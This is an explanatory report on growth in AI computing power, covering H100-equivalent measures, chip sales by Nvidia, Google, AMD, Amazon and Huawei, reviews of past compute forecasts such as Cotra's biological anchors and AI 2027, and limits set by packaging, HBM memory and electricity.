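Rubin will soon make H100 equivalents harder to interpret, because the conversion depends on the number format. One Rubin GPU equals 8.8 H100s by dense FP8 peak but 4.0 by FP16 peak. At the rate of 1,000 racks a month that Nvidia announced in December 2026, Rubin adds either 640,000 or 290,000 H100 equivalents a month. Epoch AI's 8-bit measure follows current practice at the main laboratories, but its future totals will show a jump when compared with an FP16 trend, partly because of the change in format.

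According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the 8-bit measure has also grown more slowly than the capacity for running AI agents, increasing 2.6-fold in a year compared with 4.6-fold.

### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives each designer's sales for the last quarter of 2025 in H100 equivalents.

| Designer | H100 equivalents | Share | Models trained on its chips |
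|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% | Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4, Beam |
| Google (TPU) | 976,000 | 22% | Gemini, some Claude models |
| AMD (Instinct) | 226,000 | 5% | early OLMo models |
| Amazon (Trainium) | 221,000 | 5% | some Claude models |
| Huawei (Ascend) | 132,000 | 3% | some Zhipu AI models |

Google runs its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic trains Claude on a mixture of TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. Two of the three developers with the strongest public models therefore rely heavily on chips that don't appear in lists of Nvidia GPUs. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic is the only large Trainium2 customer outside Amazon.

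There is little public information on this. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* covers the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's website in May 2026. Many of the top developers in the United States and China had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips, while TPUs were used mostly by Google. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory recorded as using Huawei's chips.

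Counting only Nvidia's chips makes an estimate of the world's computing power about a third too low, but it has affected estimates of growth much less. From the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, sales grew 2.85-fold for Nvidia and 2.86-fold for all five designers. This similarity is partly luck and may not last. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100 equivalents. That is about what Google would need to keep its 22% share if total sales followed the trend, but another such quarter would raise that share considerably.

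China's share is especially hard to establish from product lists. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power. Huawei's output hasn't closed China's gap in computing power. A large data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

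### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford a transformative AI system. Her report compared the compute that training might require with biological quantities, such as the computation in a human brain over a lifetime. It then projected how much compute a developer could buy each year, with FLOP per dollar doubling every 2.5 years and spending on the largest training run reaching $1 billion in 2025 and then doubling every two years. It also projected that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years.

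The first two parts can be compared with what happened by 2025. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, Grok 4, would have taken 350 million GPU-hours on H100s at 40% of peak and cost about $600 million at the typical contract rate of October 2025. The $1 billion forecast was therefore somewhat high, but good for one made five years ahead. By 2022, Cotra had become less confident that a run would cost that much.

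Her growth rates for the years after 2025 look less good.

| Factor | Cotra, per year after 2025 | Measured by Epoch AI, per year |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32 × | 1.35–1.49 × |
| Spending on the largest run | 1.41 × | 3.5 × |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.26–1.41 × | about 3 × |

The measured rates mostly cover the years before 2025, so they can't disprove the later projection. Spending has to slow eventually, but it hasn't slowed to 41% a year yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

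If the measured rates continued, they would exceed Cotra's by a combined factor of about six a year. By the logarithm method, spending accounts for about half of that gap, algorithms for 45% and chips for only 4%, so a perfect forecast of GPU progress would hardly have reduced it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also cites a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Tom Davidson's later model, which included AI speeding up AI research, moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043 but underestimated the same growth.

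### Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's limit

In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress in FP32 performance. Transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of an atom, so under the model, progress ends between 2027 and 2035, at a peak of 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

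Rubin has already passed the lower end of that range, with a native FP32 peak of 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, but it has two large dies, and each die alone would be below 10^14. The upper end is 7.7 times Rubin's peak. GPUs would reach it around 2033 if FP32 performance kept growing at its long-run rate of 35% a year, so the forecast may still turn out right by its own criteria.

Its main weakness as a forecast of AI compute is that it measures FP32 performance on ordinary cores. Rubin's Tensor Cores do 31 times as many operations per second in FP16, and 135 times as many in FP8, as its ordinary cores do in FP32. Nvidia achieved those gains without atom-sized transistors, although the gains from lower precision will run out too. Chip performance is also only one of the factors behind the growth of AI compute. If peak performance per chip had stopped growing while the other factors continued, AI compute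 would have grown by a factor of 3.1 to 3.5 a year instead of 5.

### The compute forecast of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario of rapid AI progress by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In its compute forecast, Romeo Dean started from 10 million H100 equivalents worldwide in March 2025 and projected 100 million by December 2027, or growth of about 2.25 times a year. He attributed a factor of 1.35 a year to better chips and 1.65 to making more of them, so better chips account for 37% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

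The forecast has held up well so far. Its starting point was right, since Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 9.6 million by the end of March 2025. Dean's rate gives 19 million for the end of 2025, against an estimate of about 20 million. It gives 34 million for the end of September 2026, somewhat below the about 40 million that the current sales trend implies.

Dean also expected the compute of the leading AI companies to grow 3.4-fold a year, because they would take a larger share of the total. Spending grew threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which is at least compatible with that forecast. Dean's forecast was easier to make than Cotra's, since it covered less than three years and began with much better data. It also treated chip production as a separate quantity with its own limits, instead of inferring growth from the specifications.

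### Packaging, memory and power

Making an AI chip requires processor dies, HBM, and a way to join them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, joins them using a process called CoWoS, which mounts the dies and memory stacks on a thin base of silicon.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, when four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. A GPU with two dies and eight memory stacks has a larger package than an H100 and takes up more of each wafer, so improving the specifications of each GPU can reduce the number of GPUs that TSMC can package.

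HBM became the tighter limit during 2025. New export controls cut off Chinese buyers, but demand from the four American designers grew fast enough to absorb nearly all the supply in the second half of the year. Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI reports that HBM's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Memory makers have sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines.

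How much a shortage of HBM limits computing power depends on the chip. An H100 has 80 GB of memory. A B300 has 288 GB and counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents, so it uses 114 GB per H100 equivalent. Rubin also has 288 GB but counts as 8.8 H100 equivalents, so it uses only 33 GB per H100 equivalent. With a fixed supply of memory, switching from the B300 to Rubin would raise 8-bit computing power about 3.5-fold, though text generation, which depends on memory, would gain less.

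Processor dies constrained AI chip production less than packaging and memory did. The four designers used more than 90% of the CoWoS and HBM supply in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic production, which also serves phones and computers. AI companies could therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but there were few other HBM buyers to outbid. Rubin moves Nvidia to a newer 3 nm process, where AI will take a larger share of production, so the supply of processor dies may become the next bottleneck.

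Finished chips also need electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold slightly fewer GPUs in the third quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024, but that their combined power rating rose from 0.66 to 1.28 GW. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the 2025 quarter's sales required about 2.5 GW of new capacity. By late 2025, AI data centres worldwide had reached tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

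Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, but if the computing power sold per quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, the electrical power those chips need still grows about 1.8-fold. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the sites for chips that Nvidia will sell in 2028 have to be under construction by the end of 2026. Permits, grid connections and satellite images of those sites may give earlier warning of a slowdown than the next data sheet.
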